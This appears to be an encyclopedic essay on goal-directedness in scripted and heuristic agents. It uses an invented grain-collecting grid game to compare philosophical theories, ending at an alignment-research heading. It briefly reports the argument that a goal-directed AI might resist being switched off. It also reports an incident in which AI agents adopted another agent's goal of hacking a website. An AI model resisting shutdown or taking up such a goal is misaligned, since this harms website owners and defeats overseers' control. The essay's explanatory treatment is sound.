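# Whether Scripted and Heuristic Agents Have Long-Term Goals, and How Goal-Directedness Is Tested

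## What is being asked when we ask whether a scripted agent has a long-term goal?

Behaviour is goal-directed when the outcome it tends to produce explains why it occurs. For example, a dog digs under a fence to get out, and a chess program gives up a knight to win the game. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers use this idea but disagree about its exact definition. A scripted agent follows fixed instructions that somebody wrote in advance, such as the if-then rules behind a character in a computer game. From outside, it can look as purposeful as the chess program. Whether it has a goal, and whether that goal is long-term, depends partly on how we define those words. A small invented game can illustrate the different definitions.

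### The village game

The game takes place on a square grid and lasts 100 turns. Sacks of grain lie in the fields. Each character owns a barn, carries at most one sack, and takes one action per turn. Its score is the number of sacks in its barn at the end. One character, the Hoarder, runs on four rules. Every turn its program tries them in order and carries out the first that fits:

1. If carrying grain and at the barn, deposit it.
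2. If carrying grain, step toward the barn.
3. If standing on grain, pick it up.
4. Otherwise, step toward the nearest visible grain.

Players would call this character greedy. The Raider has the same first two rules, but its third is to snatch a sack from any villager within reach, and its fourth is to step toward the nearest villager carrying one. The Trader starts with a stock of cloth, swaps it for grain when next to someone who has grain, and otherwise walks toward the nearest such person. Each list is a personality script, a set of rules that gives one character its own style of behaviour.

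In a quiet game, the Hoarder starts at its barn on open ground, with nobody else about and six sacks in view, at distances of 4, 6, 9, 12, 14 and 20 steps. A sack *d* steps away takes 2*d* + 2 turns to collect, counting the walk out, the pick-up, the walk back and the deposit. The five nearest sacks therefore take 10, 14, 20, 26 and 30 turns, exactly 100 in total. The Hoarder finishes with five sacks, the most that any strategy could collect.

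Two other bots can play this same game. The Replayer replays a recording of the Hoarder's 100 actions and ignores the field. The Planner has a model of the game and the formula for the score, and it searches for the course of action with the highest final score. If several are equally good, it takes the one that fills the barn soonest. Where two paths are equally short, suppose it picks the one the Hoarder would. All three bots then make the same 100 moves, so a spectator cannot tell which is which.

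### Agents, policies and scripts

All three are agents in the textbook sense. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, applies the word to anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. This definition is broad enough to include a pocket calculator, which displays 4 when someone keys in 2 + 2. Russell and Norvig acknowledge that viewing a calculator this way doesn't help anyone understand it, and they offer the concept of an agent as a tool for analysis. Calling the Hoarder an agent therefore doesn't settle whether it has goals.

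An observation is the information an agent receives on a given turn. The Hoarder observes its own position, whether it is carrying a sack, and the sacks in view. A policy is the full mapping from what an agent has observed so far to what it does, regardless of how the agent computes it. The chapter calls this mapping the "agent function" and distinguishes it from the "agent program", the concrete code that implements it. In principle, one could write any policy as a table by giving the agent every possible series of observations and recording each response. For chess, the table would need more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. The three bots agree on the few entries that the quiet game covers, but their policies may differ everywhere else.

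A script is a fixed set of instructions, written in advance, for what to do in different circumstances. The Hoarder's script consists of condition-action rules, and the feature of the situation that sets off an action is its trigger. Russell and Norvig give the example of a driver's rule: if the car in front is braking, start braking. Nilsson proposed much the same format for robots in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* (1994). His program for reaching a place has three lines: if at the place, do nothing; if facing it, move; otherwise, rotate. Like the Hoarder's program, the robot's controller scans the list from the top and acts on the first condition that holds. The textbook *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017) reports that later engineers combined such programs with automatic planning and machine learning, and used them to play robot soccer.

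The Hoarder's fourth rule is also a heuristic, a simple rule that usually works and that an agent can follow without calculating the consequences. Nobody could improve on it in the quiet game, but it does badly when the nearest sack is across a river and the bridge is far away.

A planner, by contrast, predicts the results of possible actions and picks the one that best serves a stored goal. The goal may be a utility function, which gives higher numbers to the outcomes that the agent is said to prefer. For the Planner, the number is the count of sacks in the barn after turn 100. Russell and Norvig say the two designs differ because a planner takes the future into account, while a reflex rule leads straight from the observation to the action. They add that a planner is easier to redirect. A taxi that plans its route needs only a new destination to drive somewhere else, while a taxi with fixed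 rules for when to turn needs a new set of rules.

Researchers often write such games as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description with a handful of parts. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, use one for a grid on which a language model must find its way to a marked square. In the village game the parts are these:

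- The **states** are the complete situations that can arise: where the bot stands, whether it carries a sack, which sacks remain in the field, how many are in the barn, and which turn it is.
- The **actions** open to the Hoarder are seven: a step in any of four directions, picking up, depositing and waiting.
- The **transition probabilities**, *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), give the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. In the quiet game they are all 0 or 1. A villager who wandered about at random would put some of them in between.
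- The **rewards** are numbers attached to what happens, here 1 for each deposit and 0 for everything else, so that *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*₁₀₀ equals the final score.

"Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future, which is why the state has to include the turn number. When the agent can observe the whole state, its policy becomes *π*(*a* | *s*), the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. The Planner has to find a policy with the highest expected total reward. It can't try every sequence of actions, because seven actions over 100 turns make about 3 × 10⁸⁴ sequences, so it needs a more efficient search, such as comparing whole trips. The Hoarder follows its four rules instead of searching.

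These rewards are part of the game's description, and a bot can collect them without containing any record of them. The Hoarder and the Replayer each earn five points, though points appear nowhere in either program's code. Russell and Norvig make the same distinction between a performance measure, which an observer uses to judge the agent, and a utility function, which is that measure built into the agent. One of their examples is a vacuum cleaner in a two-square world that has three if-then rules and no utility function. Under the scoring they assume, no other agent has a higher expected score.

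### Four questions in one

"Does the Hoarder have a long-term goal?" can mean any of the following:

- Does its behaviour tend toward an outcome?
- Does the agent contain a goal?
- Is the goal its own or its designer's?
- Does the goal reach far into the future?

The question about tendency concerns only what happens in the world. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, uses the language of goals in this sense, to say that agents behave in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs. When it says an AI "wants" something, it makes no claim about fear or satisfaction. A single game is a poor test of a tendency, since the barn fills up even under the Replayer. The behaviour has to lead to the outcome across a range of situations, which someone has to choose.

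Someone also has to choose how to describe the outcome. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) give the example of a mouse that heads for cheese in a maze. Its goal could be this piece of cheese, any piece, cheese it can eat right away, or staving off hunger. The Hoarder's five trips also fit several goals, such as "fill the barn", "clear the field" and "carry sacks to this particular square". Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits the system. Their examples better support the weaker claim that one course of behaviour fits many goals, but further trials can eliminate some of them. For example, moving the barn would distinguish "fill the barn" from "carry sacks to this particular square".

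Whether the agent contains a goal depends on what is inside it. The Planner's code includes the formula for the score, but the Hoarder's code refers to neither the total in the barn nor turn 100. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a 2011 essay by Scott Alexander, bases its argument on a robot like the Hoarder. The robot rolls forward, sweeps a camera around and fires a laser wherever the blue in the image passes a threshold. In a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram, it will shoot the hologram on every visit and leave the projector alone, even though an onlooker would say that it aims to rid the world of blue. Alexander calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer".

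The robot's response to the hologram does not show that it lacks a goal, because a planner with a goal could behave the same way. In the comments, Wei Dai described a second robot that models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and assigns negative utility to blue cells. It would also waste its shots on the hologram, despite having a stored goal, because its model of the world is bad. An agent can therefore fail to reach an outcome because it lacks either the goal or the ability, and Arghal and colleagues count confusing the two among the main weaknesses of purely behavioural tests. They also warn that a system with one goal may act as if it had another when that is useful to it.

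If an agent does have a goal, in either sense, we can still ask whose goal it is. Alexander imagines that a government department built the robot to attack enemies in blue uniforms, and he calls it "a confusion of levels" to assign the department's goal to the machine. Nilsson's method of writing rules shows how a designer's goal can shape a script. The programmer starts from the goal condition and works backward, so that each action brings about the condition of some rule higher in the list. The Hoarder's list has this structure. Rule 4 brings the bot to a sack, which triggers rule 3. The bot is then carrying grain, which triggers rule 2, and rule 2 brings it to the barn, where rule 1 applies. Nilsson keeps the goal condition in the program as its top line, paired with the instruction to do nothing, but the Hoarder's list has no such line.

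Some people hold that software never has goals of its own and that the goal always belongs to the human operator. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, accepts this for calculators and compilers but not for current AI agents, because treating them as if they had beliefs and desires increasingly helps people predict what they will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett named this approach the intentional stance. Levine also cites an incident of July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face from another AI agent. The incident is evidence against the view that the goal must be the operator's, but it does not show what makes a goal the agent's own, since these agents also got theirs from elsewhere. Origin alone seems a weak criterion, because people take many of their aims from parents and employers, just as the Planner got its score formula from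 a programmer.

Russell and Norvig use a different measure, autonomy. An agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own observations. Their example is the dung beetle, which fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away on the way, the beetle carries on and makes the motions of plugging the nest without it. But a Planner whose programmer had drawn its map of the village by hand would also score low on autonomy, even though a goal is written explicitly in its code.

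The remaining question is about the agent's horizon, which is how far in the future a consequence can be and still affect what the agent does now. An action can have distant consequences even if the agent's horizon is short. The Hoarder's first step leads to a deposit on turn 10 and contributes to a score on turn 100, but so does the Replayer's. Keeping one goal for a long time doesn't give an agent a long horizon either. In Levine's examples, a thermostat pursues a temperature, while a chess engine pursues checkmate and plans many moves ahead. The thermostat may hold the same setting for years and still respond only to how warm the room is now.

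Published scales for grading agents tend to treat these questions as one. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of these scales, reproduces one by Chiappetta and Mahari for an AI system's "purpose". Level 0 is "No goal representation; behavior purely reactive". At level 1 the system can restate a goal but is easy to redirect, and at level 2 it maintains goals "within a single context or short horizon". Level 0 combines a criterion about what the system represents internally with one about how it behaves. The Replayer fits this level badly because it contains no goal but doesn't react to anything either.

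### Why the answer matters

Knowing an agent's goal helps us predict what it will do in new situations. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah illustrates this in *One broad argument for AI risk is the Misspecified Goal argument* with two programs that play noughts and crosses. One reads the rules and searches for the best move, while the other looks up each position in a table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The searching program still plays perfectly, but the one using the table loses to almost anyone. A reader objected in the comments that some goal must have gone into making the table. The reply was that this goal need not be inside the AI system or be long-term.

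A script gives exact predictions wherever its rules apply. Anyone who has read the Hoarder's four lines can predict every step it takes in the quiet game without mentioning goals. If the field has no grain, however, the script no longer predicts the next step. Rule 4 calls for a step toward a sack, but there is none, so what happens next depends on some other part of the game's code. We can still predict what the Planner will do from its goal, provided we also know its model. If the model includes grain beyond the hill and there is time to fetch it, the Planner will go and look. In Levine's example, a pizza delivery drone whose map marks a highway as the customer's address will set the pizza down in traffic.

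The best-known forecast of this kind is that an AI agent with almost any goal might resist being turned off, because "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Shah points out that this is a prediction about a new situation, and that it depends on the claim that the agent pursues a goal. He says this claim could mean either that nobody understands the agent well enough to have a better model of it, or that predictions from the goal have proved accurate in new situations. The off-switch argument is much weaker under the first meaning. A spectator of the quiet game who says the Hoarder is trying to fill its barn so far has only the first kind of reason to believe it.

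## What have philosophers said makes a system goal-directed?

Philosophers have defined goal-directedness in terms of a system's behaviour, the surroundings that steer it, the history that produced it, its inner workings, or how well people can predict it. Their theories mostly agree about the dog that digs under a fence, but they differ on simple machines such as thermostats, and so also on the Hoarder.

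### Behaviour and feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. As Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a short essay by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow that helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. The essay defines purpose without mentioning minds. Under its definition, behaviour is purposeful if we may interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to another object or event.

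Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, so they add the mechanism of negative feedback, in which the gap between the object's present state and the goal controls what the object does next. In this sense, a target-seeking torpedo has a purpose of its own, but a clock doesn't, even though somebody designed it for a purpose, because its movement leads to no particular final condition. A gun doesn't either, because people can just as well fire it at random.

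The Hoarder passes this test. Each turn it steps closer to the nearest sack, and if a villager drags the sack away, the Hoarder follows. The Replayer resembles a machine in the essay that is set to run into a lamp but cannot detect light. Rosenblueth and colleagues class such behaviour as purposeful but not "teleological", a word they reserve for purpose controlled by feedback. They also grade feedback by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba follows the source of a stimulus, while a cat runs toward where the mouse is about to be. The Raider is like the amoeba, because it steps toward where a villager is standing now.

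But the Hoarder always steers by its distance to a sack or to the barn, never by a shortfall in the total, so under the feedback definition its goals last for only one leg of a trip. The definition also fits some goals better than others, since a thermostat's set temperature and contact with a ship are final conditions with a measurable error, while "as much grain as possible" is not obviously one.

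The philosopher Richard Taylor objected to nearly all of this in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He pointed out that, under the original essay's definition, a perfectly still object shows "behaviour" whenever the things around it move. He also gave the example of a pendulum that swings in a gust of wind and then settles back at its lowest point. He thought that purpose required a desire and a belief, and that people who named the goal of a lifeless machine were tacitly drawing on human purposes.

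In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener wrote that there was little in their essay to which Taylor did not "emphatically object", but they kept their position. They were even willing to find purpose in a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel, as Tugby notes in *Teleology*. Their best example, quoted in *The Things We Do*, is a car that chases a man along a road. It makes no difference to the man whether the car is controlled by a person or by sensors and machinery. This is a good argument for using goals to predict the car's behaviour, but it doesn't explain what makes "run him down" the car's goal rather than "stay close behind him", because those goals lead to different behaviour only once the car catches up.

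### Plasticity and persistence

Later writers described the pattern of behaviour more exactly and left the mechanism open. R. B. Braithwaite and others used the notions of plasticity and persistence, which Tugby (2024) defines in *The property of goal-directedness*. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different routes. It is persistent if it adjusts to changes that would otherwise have prevented the outcome. William James had already contrasted systems that adjust with systems that don't in 1890. Iron filings drawn to a magnet stay pressed against a card placed in between, whereas Romeo climbs a wall that separates him from Juliet.

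Both notions can be tested by experiment. If we move the nearest sack in the quiet game to the opposite side of the barn, again four steps away, the Hoarder walks the other way and still finishes with five sacks. The Replayer goes to the old spot, comes back with nothing and finishes with four.

However, the result depends on which outcome we test for. Suppose a river runs past the barn and the nearest sack lies on the far bank, still four squares away in a straight line but 40 steps away by the only bridge. The other five sacks lie in the direction away from the bridge, so the one across the river remains the nearest throughout the walk. If the Hoarder's program can find its way round obstacles, it spends 2 × 40 + 2 = 82 turns on that sack, then 14 on the sack six steps away, and ends with two. The Planner ignores the far bank and collects the sacks at 6, 9, 12 and 14 steps in 14 + 20 +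 26 + 30 = 90 turns, which gives it four. The Hoarder is very persistent in reaching the nearest sack, but this persistence reduces its final total.

Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) explains what such compensation requires if it isn't luck. He calls it directive correlation. For example, when an anti-aircraft gun tracks a plane, the plane's position at one moment affects both its position a few seconds later and, through the gun's predictor, where the gun points. If the plane had been elsewhere, both would have been different, but they would still have matched. In general, a response *R* and a circumstance *E* are directively correlated with respect to a later outcome *G* if some earlier event *C* affects both, and if, across a range of values that *C* might have taken, *R* and *E* would have varied together in the way needed to produce *G*. For the Hoarder, *C* is the position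 in which a sack comes into view, *E* is where the sack lies when the bot arrives, *R* is the route it walks, and *G* is standing on grain. Nothing the Replayer does depends on *C*, so its behavior doesn't meet this definition.

### The marble in the bowl

The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel gave the most careful definition in this family. He describes the parts of a system in some state *G* by variables *A*, *B*, *C* and so on. A "primary variation" is a change in one variable that would take the system out of *G* if the others stayed the same. The system is directed toward *G* if, whenever a primary variation occurs within some range, other variables change to keep the system in *G* or bring it back. The wider the range, the more goal-directed the system is. For example, mammals keep their blood at about 90% water. When an animal drinks, its kidneys remove water faster, and when it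 sweats, its muscles release water into the blood.

A marble in a bowl behaves the same way: if pushed in any direction, it rolls back to the bottom. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the equilibrium problem, because pendulums and many other things that settle into a steady state would also count as goal-directed. Nagel wanted to exclude them, since a concept that fits nearly every process doesn't distinguish anything. He therefore required the variables to be independent, meaning that any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. The marble fails this requirement because, under the laws of motion, its displacement determines the force that returns it. A steam engine with a Watt governor meets the requirement. The governor has spinning arms that spread as the engine speeds up, which reduces the supply of steam. If the governor is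 disconnected, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms.

Bedau tests several readings of this requirement. If two independent variables must govern the system, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, since the air temperature changes the band's length. If there must be two independent restoring forces, the pendulum qualifies once it has a steel bob and a magnet underneath. If the two forces must also be coordinated, the pendulum fails, but so do the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the blood and not to each other. Nagel's later version requires the compensation to depend on how the system is put together, as it does in the steam engine. But the marble's return to the bottom of the bowl also depends on how the system is put together, since the marble would no longer roll back if the bowl were smashed.

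Requiring negative feedback works better here. As Tugby explains, a feedback system has something like a sensor, which detects a variable so that the system can adjust its output, and marbles have no such thing. A thermostat has one, and so does the Hoarder, whose program reads the positions of the sacks and uses them to choose a step. This test therefore groups the Hoarder with the thermostat, which many people will find about right.

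Bedau thinks that no amount of added machinery could by itself make a system goal-directed. He imagines a pendulum whose length varies with the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, and it is no more goal-directed than a plain one. He argues that the marble lacks a goal because its coming to rest need not be good for anyone, whereas a woodpecker's hunt for grubs is good for the woodpecker, and a governor is good for the people who use the engine. The Hoarder is a game character with no welfare, and nobody is better off for having grain in an imaginary barn, but the players benefit from having an entertaining rival. If benefit determines the goal, then the Hoarder's goal, oddly, has more to do with entertainment than with grain.

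### Looking for something that isn't there

All the behavioural definitions have trouble with systems that fail to reach their goals. Tugby discusses Israel Scheffler's example of a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole when no mouse ever comes out. The cat never reaches the goal by any route, so it shows neither plasticity nor persistence. It also can't receive feedback from a mouse that doesn't exist, and its crouching would fit equally well with hoping to catch a bird. Similarly, Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that overshoots a little more with each correction and never hits its target, though it is surely as goal-directed as one that does.

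The natural repair is to define a system's goal by what it would do. The cat's goal is to catch a mouse, for example, because it would have pounced if one had appeared. But Tugby uses another of Scheffler's examples, a dog pawing at the door of a cave, to show that this definition can give the wrong goal. Suppose the dog wants to get out, but when the door opens it feels the freezing air and decides to stay. The definition implies that its goal was to stay inside all along. Adding "provided that its goal hasn't changed" would make the definition circular.

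Tugby also asks what makes it true that the cat would pounce. He suspects that any good answer has to mention the cat's goals. He proposes that goal-directedness is often a real power of the system, as fragility is a power of glass, and that no description of patterns alone can replace it.

The Hoarder is an easier case than the cat. Because of Rule 4, the bot would walk to a sack anywhere in view, and we can state that rule without using the word "goal". The Hoarder can also chase a decoy, such as a painted sack that its program misclassifies as grain. Unlike the Planner, it cannot search for grain it has never seen.

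### Guidance from outside

The biologist Daniel McShea thinks these definitions describe the right pattern but leave out its cause. In *Upper-directed systems* (2012), McShea argues that everything that seems goal-directed, from a torpedo to a food-seeking animal, moves within a larger structure that directs it. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, call this structure a field. A field can be any physically extended thing that contains the goal-directed thing and acts on it consistently. For example, a sea turtle swims back to the beach where it hatched by tracking the earth's magnetic field. The field guides the turtle wherever it starts, which accounts for plasticity, and still guides it after a current sweeps it off course, which accounts for persistence. McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, explain a homing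 torpedo in the same way. Sound from the ship surrounds the torpedo and guides it.

The strongest evidence comes from growing bodies. Babcock and McShea cite biologist Michael Levin's experiments on flatworms that had lost their heads and tails. After Levin altered the electrical state of the remaining piece, it could grow a head at each end. When he cut off both heads, the worm grew two heads again, although its genes had not changed. A pattern much larger than any single cell seems to guide each one. That pattern is outside the cell but inside the animal, so "external" here means external to what the field guides.

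Babcock and McShea accept that, under this theory, a marble in a bowl is goal-directed, though only minimally, because it is so simple. They answer the objection that almost anything can then be a field by arguing that the concept of a mechanism is just as permissive. *Living systems are targeted* (2025) challenges the theory as an account of organisms, describing it as modelling living things on artefacts and explaining their ends without reference to norms.

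In the village game, the visible grain and the barn would make up the Hoarder's field, because they surround it and redirect it after a detour. The Replayer stands in the same field, but the field doesn't affect it, so it has no goal. The theory gives sensible verdicts on these bots, but its claim that the field alone does the directing, while the machinery inside merely carries out the guidance, is a problem. If one word in rule 4 is reversed, so that the bot steps *away* from the nearest grain, the same field drives it to the edge of the map. Turtles from different beaches likewise use the same magnetic field to reach different places. The field supplies information about where things are, and the agent determines how that information is used.

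### Selection and design

Another family of theories looks to the past. Ayala (1970), in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, regards natural selection as the mechanical process that accounts for structures and behaviour directed at ends. Larry Wright turned this sort of idea into a general definition in the 1970s. A system does *B* for the sake of *G* if two conditions hold:

1. *B* tends to bring about *G*.
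2. *B* occurs because it tends to bring about *G*.

The marble fails the second condition because gravity makes it roll downhill regardless of what that leads to. A heart meets the condition because animals have hearts today partly as a result of what hearts did for their ancestors.

Ruth Millikan developed the historical part in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). Roughly, a thing's proper function is the effect that explains why earlier things of its kind survived and left copies. Something entirely new can derive a function from whatever produced it. A chameleon's skin may show a pattern that no chameleon has shown before, yet the pattern has the function of matching the background, because the colour-changing mechanism is for producing matching patterns. Tools likewise derive their functions from their makers' intentions.

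This approach accounts well for failure and malfunction. A heart that has stopped is still for pumping blood, and the cat at the mousehole can be after mice, even if it catches none, because crouching there helped earlier cats catch them. Bedau points out that on the purely behavioural theories, a defective system's goal would become whatever state it now persistently reaches. If a typing error made the Hoarder carry its grain to the pond, its goal on those theories would be to fill the pond, whereas Millikan can say that it has malfunctioned.

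The Hoarder meets Wright's conditions. Its steps toward grain tend to fill the barn, and it takes them because a programmer saw that they would and wrote rule 4 for that reason. But the programmer probably also wanted to give players a rival who looks greedy. If players had found the character dull, the studio would have changed the script, however much grain the Hoarder collected. So the script's history supports at least two purposes, and only one concerns the score.

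The same four rules could have three different origins. A programmer could have written them, a random generator could have printed them, or a tournament could have run thousands of random scripts, deleting the low scorers and copying the high scorers with small changes, until these four rules were left. The three resulting bots would behave identically in every possible village. On the historical view, the random bot has no purpose, while the tournament bot has the purpose of scoring highly, even though nobody intended it to do anything. Critics see no reason why two systems that are identical in every present respect should differ in whether they have a goal. Defenders answer that a goal in their sense explains why a system exists in its present form, and that these three bots exist for different reasons. The reply is fair, but it means that we can't use this kind of goal to predict anything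 we couldn't already predict from the script.

The feedback theorists insisted that a machine's purpose can differ from its designer's. Tugby reports that Rosenblueth and Wiener imagined a weapon that reliably homes in on innocent people, contrary to its designer's intention. They concluded that the designer's intention is not what gives a machine its goal. On this view, even a system that came about by accident could have a goal if it had the right organisation. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* relies on the same distinction. Historical theories can allow that the Hoarder itself has a purpose, but in the way that a tin opener does. It is for something and can be bad at it, but that doesn't mean it is trying to do anything.

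Evolutionary psychologists make a similar distinction about animals. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides wrote in 1992 that organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and those ancestors passed on particular tendencies, such as a taste for sugar. The taste persists where sugar is cheap and bad for us, because nothing in it refers to descendants. The Hoarder from the tournament is an executer in the same sense. High scores explain why it has its rules, but at the river it will follow them even though they lead to a score of two.

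### A goal inside the system

To many people, the obvious answer is that an agent has a goal when it wants something. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), Perry defined purpose as the determination of an action by its agreement with the agent's expectation. Under the standard theory of action in modern philosophy, which owes most to Donald Davidson, a person acts for a reason when a desire for some result and a belief about how to get it together cause the action. Later philosophers added intentions and plans, mainly to explain how people stay committed to a course of action over time. Andrew Woodfield's *Teleology* (1976) extended the belief-and-desire account to goal-directed behaviour in general. On this account, a cat is after a mouse because it wants one and believes crouching is a way to get one, whether or not a mouse exists.

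Causation alone isn't enough, as Davidson himself noticed. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and knows that letting go would do it. This thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the man falls. His desire and belief caused the fall, but he didn't drop the man on purpose. The inner state has to cause the behaviour in the right way, and philosophers still disagree about what the right way is. One common suggestion is that the state must keep guiding the movement as it unfolds, which again requires feedback.

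In the version that Tugby takes from Frederick Adams, a feedback system compares its situation with an inner representation of the target, which can be as simple as the position of a thermostat's temperature dial. On this account, the thermostat has a definite goal even when the heater is broken and the room never warms up. Woodfield doubted that such things represent anything except by analogy with minds. Tugby shares the doubt, because a representation can be about something that doesn't exist, and he finds it hard to believe that a dial has that capacity.

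Nagel had a more practical objection, which *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited and Other Essays* endorses. We attribute goals to behaviour without being able to examine any internal program that controls it, so the concept of goal-directedness can hardly depend on one. With scripted agents, though, we can read the program. The barn's location is stored in the Hoarder's program and works much like the thermostat's dial. If we change the stored coordinates, the bot will carry its grain to a different square. If Adams is right, the Hoarder contains the goal "take this to the barn" but not the goal "finish with as many sacks as possible", while the Planner contains both.

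Fred Dretske set a stricter standard in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He separated the cause that triggers a piece of behaviour from the cause that structured the system to respond in that way. When the room cools, the drop in temperature triggers the thermostat to start the heater. The drop starts the heater rather than a doorbell because an electrician wired it that way. The sensor's signal means something about temperature, which explains why the electrician connected it but doesn't give the thermostat a reason of its own. By contrast, a jay that got sick from eating a monarch butterfly now avoids monarchs. Its inner sign for "monarch" controls its behaviour because of what the sign indicated in the bird's own experience, so Dretske thought the sign's meaning does explain what the bird does.

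On this view, neither the Hoarder nor the Planner has a goal of its own, since a programmer structured both. The tournament winner doesn't have one either, because although selection explains why scripts like it exist, this particular script has learned nothing. A bot that arrived at rule 4 through its own trial and error would have a goal of its own, even if its final program matched the Hoarder's line for line. The criterion is awkward to apply to software, because a copy of the trained bot on a second computer would do everything the original does but have no experience of its own.

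Some philosophers of biology require more than learning. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) takes its summary of agents, as things that act, perceive and pursue goals, from a 2009 paper by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues. That paper also requires the norm, meaning whatever distinguishes success from failure, to come from the system itself. A bacterium that swims toward sugar keeps itself alive by doing so, and dies if it fails badly enough, so success and failure matter to it independently of any observer. This is not true of the Hoarder, because its program runs equally well with an empty barn, and the score that makes five sacks better than two comes from the rules of the game.

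In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama base the norm on coordination among a creature's own goals and habits of movement, rather than on bare survival, and count a lack of coordination as error. They analyse a well-known mistake that babies make. A baby who has found a toy under one cloth several times will often reach there again, even after watching someone hide the toy under another. The reach is an error by the baby's own standards, because it conflicts with the baby's effort to get the toy. The Hoarder's rules can't conflict like this, because the program carries out the first rule that fits and ignores the rest. An onlooker may call it a mistake when the bot crosses the river for one sack, but the crossing conflicts with nothing in the bot. A standard this strict also excludes the Planner and every chess program, so it helps more with explaining what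 is special about living things than with predicting what a machine will do next.

### Goals as useful interpretations

Nagel came to suspect that the distinction between systems with goals and systems without them might not always be objective. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* quotes a passage in which he calls this an open question and suggests that the same system may count as having goals or not, depending on the perspective and assumptions of the person studying it. Daniel Dennett built a theory on a similar idea, which he set out most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987).

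Dennett distinguishes three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its material state. For the Hoarder, this would mean following electrical charges through a processor, which is possible in principle but hopelessly impractical. From the design stance, we assume that the system will work as designed, so we read the four rules and apply them. From the intentional stance, we assume that the system is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. A player who thinks "it's greedy and it has seen that sack, so it'll go for it" is taking the intentional stance. In Dennett's view, if this strategy reliably predicts a large amount of a system's behaviour, the system really does have beliefs and desires, and no further inner fact is necessary. The standard challenge to the claim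 that predictive success is enough is Ned Block's imaginary machine, which holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table.

The thermostat barely qualifies as goal-directed. We can credit it with the belief that the room is too cold, the belief that the heater is off, and a desire for a certain temperature. Dennett points out that hardly anything about the device makes its "beliefs" concern heat, since the same device, connected differently, could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If we give it more senses, more ways to act and more knowledge of the house, fewer other interpretations will fit. He thinks there is no point in this process at which pretend beliefs turn into real ones. A lectern does not qualify, because we can predict that it will stay put without saying that it wants to stay where it is and believes that standing still is the way to do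 so. The marble is a similar case, since anyone who knows that things roll downhill gains little by adding a desire to reach the bottom.

Dennett is usually criticized for making goals depend on the observer, but his theory is about predictability, which doesn't require anyone to be interested or even present. Bedau makes three strong objections to a different view, that a goal requires somebody's interest in the outcome. If that were so, there would have been no goals before there were people, creatures that nobody ever discovers would have none, and someone who cared deeply about where a marble came to rest would give the marble a goal.

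Dennett made that reply explicit in his 1991 essay *Real Patterns*. A pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data shorter than a complete list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He had earlier imagined Martians who could predict every particle on earth by physics alone. They would foresee each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as she placed an order, but they would miss something perfectly objective if they failed to see that many other movements, such as making a phone call instead of typing a message, would have led to the same purchase. On this view, the patterns exist as a matter of fact, but the choice of which to use is partly ours, because a short description with some errors may serve one person better than a long one with none. Dennett accepts that two people may sometimes interpret the same agent differently without either being wrong. Researchers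 have since found ways to calculate this trade-off between brevity and accuracy.

The best way to predict the Hoarder depends on what we know about it. A player who has never seen the code can use the short description "it wants grain" to predict the bot's moves in thousands of unfamiliar positions, and will be right about nearly all of them in open country. At the river, the player would wrongly expect the bot to leave the far sack alone, as a greedy and sensible rival would. Someone who has read the script wouldn't make this mistake. Its four rules are about as short as the description "it wants grain" and have no exceptions, so the design stance is better for that reader. The pattern the player sees is still real, since it would be there even if nobody were watching. But the goal that best fits it is "get the nearest grain in sight", and the player will have to give up the broader goal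 of wanting grain to keep predicting correctly.

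## How do alignment researchers define goal-directedness?

AI alignment researchers study how to get AI systems to do what people intend. Many of their forecasts, including the one about the off switch, assume that an AI system pursues a goal. For years, researchers usually justified this assumption with a theorem about rational choice. Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that the theorem doesn't support it, so researchers needed a definition of goal-directedness that doesn't rest on the theorem.

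### Coherence without a goal

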